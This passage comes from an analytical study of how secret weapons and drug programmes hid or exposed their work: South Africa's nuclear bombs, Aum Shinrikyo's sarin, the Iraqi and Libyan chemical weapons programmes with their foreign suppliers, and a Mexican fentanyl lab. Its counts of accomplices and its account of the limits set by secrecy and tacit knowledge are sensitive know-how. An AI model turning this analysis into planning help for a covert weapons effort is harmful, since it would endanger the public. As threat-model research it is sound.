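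The factory was a plain, windowless building deep inside another Armscor site, where engineers tested vehicles on hilly tracks. The sign at the turn-off said "Workshop". Too much visible security could also give the secret away. When Armscor later moved uranium out of Circle at night, it posted soldiers along the road. Local people became curious, and one demanded to know what was going on. Armscor withdrew the soldiers, and later shipments attracted less attention.

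Even some Cabinet ministers did not know about the decision to build weapons, according to Engineering News' *Koeberg contract and SA's covert nuclear arms programme*. F. W. de Klerk, who did know and later became president, said the Cabinet never discussed the programme.

The programme got less outside help than its managers had expected, and Circle had to make many items itself. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* reports that secrecy often left the South Africans with low-tech equipment, and that they smuggled in some essential items. Circle opened in 1981 but did not complete a weapon that met Armscor's standards until August 1987. Armscor blamed the delay on these strict standards and on having to make so much in-house.

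Kelley has a less flattering explanation for the delay. He was the only member of the inspection team cleared to examine the weapon designs, and he says a test in about 1982 revealed a serious safety defect that took until 1988 to fix. He thinks other histories have ignored or covered up this gap. If he is right, secrecy caused less of the delay than Armscor suggested.

But secrecy may also have deprived the programme of some expertise. After foreign governments discovered the board's test site in 1977, the government gave the weapons work to Armscor, which it trusted more with security. Only a small group of key people moved from the board to Circle. In the University of Pretoria survey, physicists made up about 19 percent of the respondents from the board's division and 4 percent of those from Circle. The survey attributes the difference to a change in the work, since the board had already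 done most of the physics. Kelley says that Circle's engineers did not understand physics.

### What outsiders knew

From 1978 the South African government's policy was neither to confirm nor to deny that it had nuclear weapons. If the country faced defeat in a war, the government would privately tell the United States about them, and if no help came it would announce them publicly or test one. Foreign suspicion suited this policy, so the government mainly had to hide the details, such as where it made the weapons and how many it had.

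Outsiders learned early that there was a programme. Horton reports that scientists at the board, proud of their work, told visitors about it privately in the 1970s. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval base commander who spied for the Soviets, says the Soviet Union showed the United States evidence of the programme in 1976 and asked for help in stopping it. The Soviets mentioned a military strike on the enrichment plant as one option, but the Americans rejected it. Gerhardt heard this second-hand, from a Russian.

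The evidence is better for what happened the next year. The board had prepared a test site in the Kalahari Desert without trying to conceal it. On 30 July 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed the site, and within days the Soviet Union told the United States. By the end of August an American official had told the Washington Post that he was "99 percent certain" the site was for an atomic test. South Africa had planned a rehearsal without bomb-grade uranium, but it abandoned the site under pressure from several governments.

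The programme was therefore exposed by August 1977 at the latest, 12 years before it ended. Foreign governments stopped a test, but South Africa kept building weapons. In the late 1970s a former employee of the board defected to the United States and told American intelligence about the explosives work. By 1983 most analysts, inside and outside governments, assumed that the weapons programme existed. A partly declassified American intelligence report from that year, which Barletta and Ellington quote, dates its start to 1973.

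Outsiders knew about South Africa's enrichment plant, but not when it began making bomb-grade uranium or how much it produced. History News Network's *Apartheid Regime's Nuclear Weapons Program Eluded Outside Investigators* describes more than thirty American government documents on the country's nuclear activities, many of them originally top secret, and reports that the intelligence agencies never penetrated the secrecy around the programme. Albright similarly concludes that Circle was "essentially invisible to prying intelligence".

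De Klerk ordered the end of the programme soon after he became president in 1989, and he wanted the weapons gone before anyone could confirm they had existed. Workers at Circle removed walls and dug out the concrete floor of the main uranium workshop so that officials could plausibly deny the programme. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had to declare its nuclear material but not its past weapons work. When IAEA inspectors arrived that November, the large stock of bomb-grade uranium made them suspect a weapons programme. Western intelligence had also told the agency about one of the board's old test buildings.

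The IAEA could not publish its suspicions, but the press soon learned about the uranium from leaks. In late 1992 the African National Congress, which was negotiating an end to white rule, accused the government of hiding some of the material. De Klerk announced the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993, complaining that the accusations were turning into a campaign.

Even then he disclosed only part of the story. According to South African History Online, the government had destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents about the programme. The IAEA later lost most of its daily records of the 1993 visits, and a file clerk destroyed some that had been found again.

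In March 1994, sixteen former employees threatened to sell what they knew to the highest bidder unless they received more than $1 million in redundancy pay. Armscor took them to court, and they dropped the threat. Some of them later told the University of Pretoria researchers that they had been bluffing. As far as those researchers knew, none of the programme's former staff had later helped another country build a bomb. But the researchers found the people they surveyed through an informal list kept by an old boys' club of former employees, which someone who had sold secrets might well have avoided.

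## Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons programme

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had none of the South African government's powers to vet weapons staff, bind them by contract and prosecute them for talking. Unlike Khan, it also had no state laboratory behind it. It still built a chemical weapons factory near Mount Fuji in 1993, using about 100 of its own members. The factory never produced a finished weapon, but a few people in a small laboratory nearby made sarin, a nerve agent, which the group used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

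*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, is the fullest inside account. The second edition, also published in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (2012), lists 25 interviews with six members or former members. Twenty were with two men, the chemist Masami Tsuchiya and the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa, who were both awaiting execution. The prison limited each interview to an hour and didn't allow recordings. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to talk, and Hideo Murai, who directed much of the weapons work, had died.

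Tsuchiya and Nakagawa had an obvious motive to say that they had only followed orders. Danzig and colleagues still find them largely credible because they spoke long after their convictions, often admitted guilt, and gave statements consistent with other accounts. However, each man mostly blamed somebody else for the incompetence that ruined the factory.

### From yoga school to weapons

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. It became Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, when it had 1,300 members, and by the end of 1989 it had about 4,000. Some became renunciates, monks and nuns who cut off their families, gave the group everything they owned and lived in its communes. The group had three renunciates at the end of 1986 and 390 at the end of 1989.

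The first crime of Aum's leaders was secretly burning the body of a member who drowned during a religious exercise in 1988. They hid the death because they were applying for legal recognition as a religion. Early in 1989 they strangled the dead man's friend Shuji Taguchi, who wanted to leave the group. That November six men murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and baby son.

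Asahara then ran for parliament with 24 of his followers. All 25 lost, and Asahara won only 1,783 votes. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, thinks this defeat triggered the group's decision to bring about the apocalypse Asahara had been predicting. Within weeks Asahara ordered his scientists to make a biological weapon. The group also started work on chemical weapons that year, but dropped both programmes after police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase. It resumed work on biological weapons in 1992 and on chemical weapons in 1993.

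### How many people, and what they knew

Bleek puts membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Criminal Element's *Cults, Control, and How Good People Do Bad Things* gives 9,000, plus some 30,000 abroad, without citing a source. Renunciates are more useful to count, since they lived and worked full time on the sites, but the published counts of them stop in 1989. Their number must have risen a good deal after that, because about 1,000 people attended a seminar in the spring of 1990 and many of them renounced on the spot.

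The groups in the table overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Group | Number | What they knew about the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Members in Japan, 1995 | About 10,000 | Probably nothing, in most cases |
| Renunciates, end of 1989 | 390 | Mostly little or nothing |
| Heads of Aum's departments, 1994 | 20 | Mixed; Asahara kept most of the women close to him out of the violence |
| Builders and staff of the factory | About 100 | Unclear |
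| Leaders with scientific or technical training | 6 | Knew |
| Laboratory team, late 1993 | 5 | Knew that they were making sarin |
| Subway attackers and their drivers | 10 | Knew |

Nobody has published a total for the people who knew about the sarin. Danzig and colleagues connect roughly a dozen people with ordering, making or packing it. Five men released it on the subway and five more drove them. Allowing for some overlap, the group had at least 20 accomplices in the sense used here. There were probably others, since Danzig and colleagues do not say how many people took part in the Matsumoto attack.

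Including the factory staff could raise this number to more than 100 or barely change it, depending on how many knew that they were making a weapon. According to Bleek, ordinary members helped "likely often unknowingly" and had no direct part in the attacks. Danzig and colleagues say that almost everyone outside the leadership was ignorant to some degree. Many members believed that enemies were about to attack Aum with the same sorts of weapons it was developing, and saw themselves as defenders. Someone who believed that the factory made nerve agent for self-defence still knew that it made a weapon, and so counts as a knowing participant. Neither Bleek nor Danzig and colleagues estimate how many of the 100 knew this, or report what the staff were told about their own jobs.

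Tsuchiya says that he too was first told the work was for self-defence. In June 1993 Murai told him that the group might face a chemical attack and asked him to work out how to identify the poison. Murai then asked for a small amount of sarin for comparison. Tsuchiya says he saw nothing illegal in this, so he did not disguise his equipment orders. After he succeeded, Murai asked for about 70 tonnes. This was far more than identification could require, so by then Tsuchiya was a knowing participant, even if he had believed the explanation before. He says he was reluctant and did not know how the group would use what he made.

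These figures leave out everyone outside the group. A well-known Japanese company rented Aum some laboratory equipment, presumably in good faith. Russians may also have helped. A senior member testified in 1997 that the factory's design had come from a Russian source and that Aum had paid a senior Russian official 10 million yen. Danzig and colleagues found no evidence of Russian help with the method for making sarin, although they allow that Russian information may have helped Aum plan the factory.

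### Faith, fear and shared guilt

Asahara presented himself as a saviour, and his followers treated even his stranger orders as the will of God. In April 1989, soon after the killing of Taguchi, he began to preach that an enlightened person may kill someone who is accumulating bad karma, because this saves the victim's soul. The killers therefore got their justification after the fact. Belief varied, however. One member later testified that they had all thought Asahara's ideas ridiculous, because they knew which magazines and cartoons he had taken them from.

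Renunciates had practical reasons to stay as well. They had handed over their savings and broken with their families, so anyone who left had to start again with nothing. They were more likely to stay when they saw little of the outside world, and many of those who left the communes to campaign in the 1990 election never came back.

Asahara punished members who showed doubt. Nakagawa had been a renunciate for about two months when he helped murder the Sakamotos, and he became depressed afterwards. When Murai reported this, Asahara had Nakagawa locked for a month in a cell barely large enough to lie down in, where a video of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told his interviewers that the experience had increased his trust in Asahara. Another of the killers was just as distressed, and Asahara won him back by hugging him.

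Asahara also made sure several people took part in each crime. Toshihiro Ouchi, who was involved in the Taguchi killing, testified that the participants watched one another and that each assumed somebody else would object if something was wrong. A few days after the Sakamoto murders, a senior aide read the killers the criminal law on terrorism, which carried the death penalty. Bleek thinks this shared guilt made it hard for members of the inner circle to even consider leaving.

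One of them, Kazuaki Okazaki, did leave. He had helped to kill Taguchi and the Sakamotos, and he ran off with $1.5 million of the group's money around the time of the election. He then demanded a share of it in return for his silence, and turned himself in only after the subway attack. He kept quiet about four murders for five years, although he left too early to know about the sarin.

Aum was harsher with people it could not implicate or buy. It killed Taguchi because Asahara feared he would tell the police about the drowning. Fair Observer reports that Taguchi had said he would. In December 1994 the group used a nerve agent to attack an 83-year-old man who had sheltered five former members, and killed a 28-year-old office worker it suspected of informing for the police.

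### Plenty of money, few engineers

The group got capital from renunciates' property and sold rituals to other members. One ritual, which involved drinking a vial of Asahara's blood, cost thousands of dollars. The election campaign cost about $7 million and temporarily put the group in financial difficulty. The United Nations later estimated that the factory and its contents had cost $30 million.

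Aum spent this money on land and supplies through front companies. In 1990 it used one to buy the site of its first chemical works, in the village of Namino. In 1993 it set up two more to supply the factory, both run by Tomomitsu Niimi, who had taken part in the Sakamoto murders. Aum did not have to share its secret with an outside businessman, which Khan had done, because its members already did whatever the leadership asked.

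Danzig and colleagues conclude that Aum had enough money and little trouble getting information or materials, but lacked people who were both trusted and good at the job. A government or company starting a technical programme can advertise for specialists, but Aum chose from its trusted believers, picking whoever seemed closest to what it needed. Its six scientific leaders included a physicist, an electronics engineer and a man who had trained in landscape planning and worked on golf courses.

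The biological programme went badly. Endo had been a graduate student in virology before he became a renunciate, but the weapons he tried to make depended on bacteria. The group released his products dozens of times in and around Tokyo between 1990 and 1993, but these releases are not known to have harmed anyone. One member nearly drowned after falling into a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin, but did not fall ill.

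Danzig and his co-authors attribute much of the biological programme's failure to a lack of tacit knowledge. They compare growing dangerous bacteria to playing a sport or speaking a foreign language, which nobody learns quickly from books. Danzig said at the launch of their report that biology requires "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry and learned what he needed about sarin mainly from scientific literature. Bleek agrees that tacit knowledge mattered but thinks the biological programme had so many faults that fixing any one would not have saved it.

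Secrecy made the faults harder to find. Endo blamed the spraying equipment, others suspected the bacteria, and the group could not ask an outside expert. Endo's rank also protected him. He was "health minister" in Aum's imitation government, a position he owed largely to his religious standing and fundraising. Danzig said at the launch that leaders often exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. When the group tried to kill the head of a rival religious movement in November 1993, it used both sarin and Endo's toxin. The authors suspect that Endo wanted to claim part of the credit.

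### A laboratory that worked and a factory that didn't

Murai assigned four people to help Tsuchiya make sarin in the laboratory: his own wife, Nakagawa, Nakagawa's girlfriend and a bodyguard. He picked them because he considered them reliable. All four outranked Tsuchiya, who says he was in no position to refuse them. This team made the sarin for the early attacks, but the largest amount Tsuchiya remembered making was about 30 kilograms, less than a two-thousandth of the 70 tonnes Murai wanted.

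The factory was supposed to make up the difference. Members worked on it around the clock, and the leaders declared it complete in September 1993. The first edition of the CNAS study reported that mass production had yielded a small amount of sarin. After further interviews, Danzig and colleagues withdrew this claim and concluded that the factory had never made the finished product.

Nakagawa blames Murai and another leader, Kazuyoshi Takizawa, who in his view did not know how to manage a large project and simply tried to scale up Tsuchiya's laboratory work. Poor workmanship caused leaks, and a serious accident occurred in July 1994. Tsuchiya objected that year to a method that Nakagawa and Takizawa favoured, and says he was severely scolded for it. He thinks he lost the argument because of his low rank. He was also a bottleneck, because his superiors kept giving him other things to make,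 including illegal drugs and explosives.

Fumihiro Joyu, Aum's "foreign minister", tried and failed to recruit a Russian engineer with experience of making sarin. The leaders evidently realised that they needed an outsider, even if recruiting one risked exposing the programme. The factory stopped work in December 1994. Nakagawa believes that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years, but nobody can test this.

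Tacit knowledge therefore mattered in the chemical programme too. The distinction between biology and chemistry holds for small amounts, which one trained chemist and four trusted helpers could make. Industrial production required experience that none of the 100 people at the factory seems to have had, and more workers like them would not have supplied it. Aum's 10,000 members mattered mainly as a source of money and as the pool from which it had to find its specialists. Even with that many members and years of recruiting at universities, its chemical programme depended on one capable chemist, who had first come to a meditation hall with a friend.

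Keeping the work among the leaders had another drawback. The 1990 arrests put three of them in jail for about 50 days, and the lawsuits that followed took up much of the others' time, so the weapons work suffered. In December 1993, Murai and Niimi drove out to release sarin in a truck that Takizawa had warned Murai would catch fire. It did, and Niimi was badly poisoned. They abandoned the attack, and Niimi survived only because he received an antidote.

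### What the police missed

Aum was always conspicuous. Parents complained about it, a weekly magazine ran a seven-part exposé in 1989, and relatives found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' flat after the family disappeared. Police came to question the group 16 days after the murders. Asahara and several of the killers had already gone to Germany.

In the summer of 1993 people living near an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell, which came from the anthrax project. Police took samples, but according to Bleek nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The group moved the work to the countryside. That September, Australian customs officers found chemicals in the luggage of an Aum party travelling to a remote sheep station, and a court fined Endo and Nakagawa for bringing dangerous goods onto an aircraft.

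The Matsumoto attack targeted judges who were about to rule on a case involving Aum, but the police concentrated on a local man who had herbicide in his house. People living near the factory complained of smells in July 1994. After another leak in November, police took soil from just outside the site and found chemical traces that pointed to sarin production. Newspapers reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police planned a raid only after a fingerprint linked an Aum member to a kidnapping, and they set it for 22 March.

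Danzig and colleagues give several reasons for the delay. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the police needed evidence of a particular murder, assault or kidnapping. Police forces were fragmented, and terrorism was not a high priority. Religious organisations also had wide freedom. Aum had won legal recognition as a religion in August 1989 by besieging officials with protests and threatening to sue the governor of Tokyo, and this gave it some protection from state interference. Officials remained cautious even after the subway attack. According to FAS, the government withdrew Aum's recognition in October 1995, but a government panel decided in 1997 not to outlaw the group.

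The legal gap explains why the soil samples were not enough for an arrest. It is a poor explanation for the earlier failures, because police had good reason from 1989 to suspect Aum of a murder, which was already illegal. Still, the group was harder to judge at the time than it is now, because it was also prospecting for uranium in Australia and discussing plasma weapons. Danzig and colleagues point out that an informant who knew only about the uranium would have called Aum malicious but basically harmless.

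Secrecy and official reluctance thus protected Aum at different stages. Until the Matsumoto attack, much of the protection came from secrecy. The people who knew most were few, deeply implicated and afraid, and none of them is known to have gone to the authorities about the sarin. But their silence could not hide smells, leaks or dead bystanders. From November 1994 the police had physical evidence from beside the factory, which counts as exposure as defined here. The group survived for another four months because the police did not act on that evidence.

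Danzig and colleagues judge that police pressure during this delay did little to deter Aum but disrupted its work very effectively. After the 1990 arrests, the group expected a raid and dismantled its weapons work. Newspaper reports in January 1995 led it to destroy its stock of nerve agent, which took until the end of February. In March it learned of the planned raid and decided within days to attack the subway lines that ran past police headquarters. Tsuchiya hurriedly made a new batch of sarin from an ingredient that Nakagawa had hidden, and this batch was about half as pure as the sarin released at Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues think that many more people would have died if Aum had still had its original supply.

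Police raided the group's sites on 22 March, two days after the subway attack. Bleek notes that the attack led to the arrest of Asahara and other key members.

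## Chemical weapons programmes in Iraq and Libya and their foreign suppliers

Aum Shinrikyo tried to build a chemical weapons factory mostly with its own members, and the factory never worked. A government with money can hire the missing skills abroad, as Iraq and Libya did in the 1980s. Iraq had well over a thousand people working on chemical weapons at home, but for about three years it got one essential ingredient entirely through a Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat. Libya paid a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, to help it build a factory at Rabta under the pretence of making medicines and insecticides. In both cases the courts convicted only a handful of foreigners.

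### Iraq's workforce

Iraq began producing chemical weapons on a large scale in 1981, early in its war with Iran. An earlier attempt ended in 1978, when the government closed its first research institute and imprisoned the founder and several of his staff for fraud and embezzlement, according to the CIA's *Al Muthanna Chemical Weapons Complex*. That document is an annex to the final report of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion.

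The new programme's main site was a complex near Samarra, later called the Muthanna State Establishment. *Interlinks between Iraq's Weapons Programmes*, by the United Nations inspection body UNMOVIC, puts the staff there at about 1,000 between 1987 and 1989. It estimates that 1,500 to 2,000 people worked directly on chemical weapons between 1981 and 1991. About 60 of them had doctorates, some 200 were engineers and about 600 were technicians who ran the equipment, which leaves at least 600 in other jobs. Hundreds more in other state organisations made munitions, bought materials or put up buildings.

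Iraq itself named only about 200 people. The inspectors found another 1,400 names, seven-eighths of the total, in documents including the complex's telephone directory and the minutes of Ba'ath party meetings.

The number of accomplices among the staff is harder to estimate. Iraqis knew the complex as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, and some of its foreign labourers may have believed it was a pesticide plant. The people who filled bombs with mustard gas must have known otherwise. After Iranian aircraft attacked the site in the summer of 1985, even the labourers must have had doubts. Most of the skilled staff were probably accomplices. Like South Africa, Iraq had little reason to keep the number of accomplices low, since it could transfer technicians from its oil refineries.

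UNMOVIC's *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) explains that in the early 1980s Iraq could make neither the process equipment nor the precursors. About 80 percent of the specialists with doctorates and 40 percent of the engineers had studied or trained abroad, and Egyptian experts came to advise on production and munitions.

West German businesses supervised construction at Samarra under cover of pesticide production, according to the main Iraq Survey Group report (CIA, 2004). It is unclear how many of their employees believed the cover story. UNMOVIC notes that Iraq did need pesticides for its farms, but the Survey Group's annex describes the German equipment and buildings as designed solely for making chemical and biological weapons agents. If that is right, the designers can hardly have been fooled, although a salesman or a welder could have been.

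UNMOVIC (2005) counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes combined, and about 80 foreign bank branches that handled transactions. The suppliers ranged from government agencies to individual middlemen. As with the companies in Khan's network, the total is poor evidence of who knew they were supplying weapons programmes.

### Van Anraat's share

Van Anraat dealt in thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas also used in the textile industry. He bought it in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. Between 1985 and early 1988 he delivered at least 1,116 tons in twenty shipments. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) reproduces the main findings of the Dutch appeal court that convicted him in 2007.

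The appeal court put van Anraat's share at no less than 38 percent of the thiodiglycol Iraq obtained from 1980 to 1988. The Hague District Court (2010), which had to calculate his profits, used a higher total of 3,225 tons, taken from a declaration Iraq made in 1995. His 1,116 tons would be about 35 percent of that total. The expert who provided the total thought van Anraat had delivered 1,400 tons, or about 43 percent.

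These percentages understate his importance because they cover the whole period from 1980 to 1988, and his competitors had stopped selling by the end of 1984. The appeal court found that Iraq depended on him completely for new supplies from 1985. He therefore accounted for a little over a third of the trade overall, but all of it in the last three years, when Iraq carried out the attacks for which the court held him partly responsible.

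Very few people seem to have worked with him. The appeal court convicted him "together with his co-perpetrators", but its conclusion does not name them or give their number. Hisjiro Tanaka, a Japanese business partner, testified that he had helped buy the chemicals from Japanese and American manufacturers between 1984 and 1988. In 1989 an official of Nu Kraft Mercantile, a trading company in Brooklyn, surrendered to the American authorities in the same case. JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast* reports that Nu Kraft had bought 500 tons in four shipments from an American manufacturer, Alcolac. Alcolac pleaded guilty to one count of knowingly violating export laws.

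That makes three individuals, plus whoever approved the sales at Alcolac, so half a dozen is a reasonable guess for the people close to the trade. Fewer may have been accomplices, because the Nu Kraft official's arrest does not prove guilt, and someone at Alcolac could have known that an export was illegal without knowing that the chemical would become mustard gas in Iraq. Dockers, ships' crews and bank clerks were also involved, presumably without knowing the trade's purpose, and nobody seems to have counted them.

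### What the courts found he knew

Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for textiles. By his account, he already sold yarn to Iraq, had no specialist knowledge of chemistry, and dealt with the oil ministry rather than the military. The claim about the ministry fits the inspectors' finding that the state organisation for oil and gas refineries bought thousands of tonnes of precursors for the weapons programme.

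The evidence against van Anraat was still strong. AFP's *Dutchman accused over Iraq genocide 'knew possible fatal use of chemicals'* (2005) reports that Tanaka told the court that all the manufacturers they bought from "told us that it could be made into poison gas". Experts said that the textile and leather industries could not explain the quantities. One testified that inspectors had found no factory in Iraq equipped to make textile dye or printing ink. Van Anraat had also hidden where the cargoes were going, which the judges took as a sign that he knew what the chemicals were for.

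When victims sued him for damages, the Hague appeal court (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2015) relied on the earlier finding that he had learned the destination and purpose of what he delivered during 1984, or by 1986 at the latest. He was therefore a knowing participant for most or all of the time he was making deliveries. The criminal court had concluded that he acted purely for profit. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide, because the evidence did not show that he knew of any genocidal intent, but convicted him of complicity in war crimes. His final sentence was sixteen and a half years.

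None of this settles whether Iraq could have managed without van Anraat. Under Dutch law, an accessory's help need only have made the crime easier; it does not have to be indispensable, as the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* explains. The judge at his first trial told him that he could not defend himself by arguing that the attacks would have happened anyway (quoted in Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*). A civil court later called his conduct an indispensable link in the chain of causes, but that describes how Iraq actually obtained the chemical and leaves open whether someone else would have sold it.

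There is some evidence that someone else would have supplied Iraq if van Anraat had not. He had himself replaced suppliers who dropped out, and the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel names two other Dutch companies that sold chemicals to Iraq. His first cargo arrived towards the summer of 1985, so Iraq went at least several months without a delivery. This gap did not visibly hold up the programme, perhaps because Iraq had stocks to draw on. Mustard production rose from 150 tons in 1983 to 350 tons in 1985, according to the Iraq Survey Group.

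However, the appeal court noted that by then many, if not all, of the other suppliers had pulled out under international pressure. A broker is easy to replace only while other brokers are willing to take the work. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the Iraqi government saw its dependence on foreign precursors as a weakness and took steps to make its own. UNMOVIC reports that several such projects began after 1988 and that the 1991 Gulf War interrupted them.

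The programme was public knowledge before anyone stopped van Anraat. The BBC broadcast the documentary "Secrets of Samarra" in October 1986, and he kept delivering for more than a year afterwards. Foreign governments could not identify the factory's suppliers from its location, and bombing it was an option only for a country already at war with Iraq. An American investigation traced four of the shipments to him. At the Americans' request, Italian police arrested him in Milan in January 1989, five months after Iraq had halted production because the war was over. Expatica (2004) reports that he was released after two months to await extradition and fled to Iraq, where he lived until the invasion of 2003.

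### Imhausen-Chemie and the Rabta plant

Imhausen-Chemie took on a much larger job in 1984, when its head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, accepted a $150 million contract from Libya, supposedly for a plant to make pharmaceuticals and insecticides. According to Time's *The Wages of Death*, he admitted at his trial that he soon realised the plant was for nerve gas. He carried on, set up a dummy company in Hong Kong and made a $12 million profit.

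A court in Mannheim convicted him and sentenced him to five years in prison. In 1991 a Mannheim court convicted three more of the company's managers (its senior chemist and two leading engineers). They received sentences of 10 to 16 months and fines totalling more than $150,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. One of the three, Eugen Lang, admitted he had known since 1986 that the firm was helping Libya with poison gas. JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas* describes how he produced a cheque in court for 225,000 marks, which he said was his bonus from the Rabta project, and announced that he was giving it away.

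At least four senior people at Imhausen-Chemie were therefore accomplices, including Hippenstiel-Imhausen, who was the organiser on the German side. They may have found out earlier than they said, because a defendant looks better if he was deceived at the start. West German law was so weak that prosecutors could not charge Hippenstiel-Imhausen with helping to make chemical weapons, only with lesser offences such as breaking export rules. The short sentences are therefore not evidence that the defendants knew little.

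The number of people who helped without knowing is much less certain. According to the Los Angeles Times' *German Tied to Libya Held*, prosecutors in May 1989 were investigating "several other West German firms" besides Imhausen-Chemie. An investigation does not show that a firm knew what it was helping to build, or even that it took part. The size of the workforce at Rabta is also unclear. Aum's factory cost about $30 million and occupied about 100 of its members, so a plant with a $150 million contract probably took several hundred people, including those who made its equipment in Germany. This is a rough guess, since Aum did not pay normal wages, but it would mean there were dozens of workers for every convicted manager.

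The affair became public in early 1989, about five years after the contract. Chancellor Helmut Kohl and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, at first rejected the accusations, which came mainly from leaked American intelligence reports. Hippenstiel-Imhausen resigned in March, and police arrested him in May. Libya insisted that the plant would make only medicines. It is unclear how American intelligence learned of the project, or whether one of the people who knew had talked.

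Exposure disrupted the Rabta plant but may not have stopped it. JTA's *German Industrialist Charged on Poison Gas Export to Libya* reports that, according to American intelligence, the plant restarted in early March 1990 after a pause of about a year. A week later, a suspicious fire, which Gaddafi blamed on West Germany, reportedly put it out of action.

### Replacing a broker and replacing a builder

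Van Anraat sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a standard product that several manufacturers made, and supplies from Japan were as useful to Iraq as supplies from the United States. Iraq needed him to find sellers, arrange payment and lie about the destination. Another unscrupulous trader with a few contacts could have done the same without knowing anything about how van Anraat had worked.

A chemical plant is different because its parts have to work together. If the main contractor drops out halfway, the customer must find another firm with the right engineers, who must then understand a design that somebody else began. Much of the knowledge they need is tacit and held by the people who have just left. The new firm may also have to deal with subcontractors who took instructions from the old one and can no longer believe the cover story after newspapers have reported on it.

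Libya's later purchases are consistent with this. DW's *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal* (2008) describes three businessmen who earned 12 million marks by supplying Libya with equipment, some of it for making poison gas, while the country was under an arms embargo. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported another case, in which a company in Bombay supplied the equipment and Indian engineers were building the plant in 1994. Libya was still having equipment installed five years after losing Imhausen-Chemie, whereas Iraq had found a new source of thiodiglycol in about a year. Prosecutors could not say whether the equipment installed at Rabta had ever run.

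The comparison is not entirely fair, because Libya was under an embargo and the Americans were watching it closely, while Iraq in 1984 was much freer to shop around. The two suppliers also worked at different stages. Iraq already had a working factory, which West German firms had helped to build, by the time van Anraat's first cargo arrived. His half-dozen associates were enough to keep that factory supplied, but they could not have created it. Using their number for a whole chemical weapons programme in a threat model would leave out both the builders and the 1,500 to 2,000 Iraqis.

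The kind of supplier also affects who has to know what is being made. Van Anraat could plausibly claim to know no chemistry because his work didn't require it. The managers convicted alongside the head of Imhausen-Chemie were a chemist and two engineers, whose jobs required them to understand what they were building.

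## Illicit synthetic drug production, from single laboratories to Mexican cartels

Illicit drugs take many more people to distribute than to make. Iraq could store its chemical weapons until the army wanted them, but a drug maker earns nothing until the product reaches thousands of strangers. In two well-documented cases, a handful of people in one laboratory seem to have made enough of a drug to affect national statistics. The Mexican cartels may have more than 150,000 members, but much of their work is unrelated to chemistry, and much of it isn't secret.

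### The laboratory near Toluca

In April 2006, health officials in Camden, New Jersey, reported a surge in overdoses, and other American cities soon did too. The cause was illegally made fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin. Dealers mostly sold it mixed with heroin or cocaine. *Nonpharmaceutical Fentanyl-Related Deaths*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, counts 1,013 deaths between April 2005 and March 2007. The true number was probably higher, because the count covered only six state and local jurisdictions and missed some deaths there. For example, it included 86 deaths from New Jersey, but a later review of the state's records found another 92 in 2006.

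American officials blamed much of this on a laboratory near Toluca, outside Mexico City, and its chemist, Ricardo Valdez. *A deadly path* (Schaefer and Swickard, 2007) reports that Valdez spent 11 years in an American prison for making fentanyl before the United States deported him to Mexico in 2003. He and an accountant friend then founded a chemical company, Distribuidora Talios, in an industrial town. In May 2006 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) received a tip, and ten Mexican agents raided the company and jailed Valdez and three others. Fox News (2015) reports that John Walters, the White House drug policy chief, put the number of arrests at five.

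The agents filmed Valdez saying he had made perhaps five kilograms of "synthetic heroin". American officials said he later raised this to ten kilograms, enough for some 80 million doses. Valdez has since said that he ran an honest company and that the agents punched him to get the confession. The agents found only residue in the building, so nobody could check how much of the drug had already left.

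The link between the laboratory and the deaths is plausible but not certain. The CDC report says only that the fentanyl used in Chicago and Detroit "is believed to have come" from a site in Mexico. The counties containing those cities had 579 of the 1,013 deaths. Walters called the laboratory the principal source but thought there might be others. The timing supports his view. Monthly deaths peaked at 150 in June 2006, when fentanyl made before the raid would still have been reaching users, and fell to one by February 2007. Police were also arresting sellers during those months, which may have contributed to the decline. In the Honolulu Advertiser's *U.S. fentanyl deaths topped 1,000 over 2 years*, the CDC study's lead author, T. Stephen Jones, calls the closure of the laboratory "probably a major factor".

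Far more people sold the drug than made it. Dawn's *Killer painkiller* reports on indictments that named 13 people in Mexico and seven members of the Mickey Cobras, a Chicago gang. A year earlier, prosecutors had charged 47 gang members and associates. That makes about 50 people selling in Chicago, roughly ten times the number arrested at the laboratory. If the charges were right, nearly all of these sellers were accomplices. Detroit and Philadelphia had their own sellers. Someone selling packets stamped "Lethal Injection" might not have known that his heroin contained fentanyl, but he would have known he was selling an illegal drug, so a cover story like the one told to the Malaysian machinists would not have fooled him.

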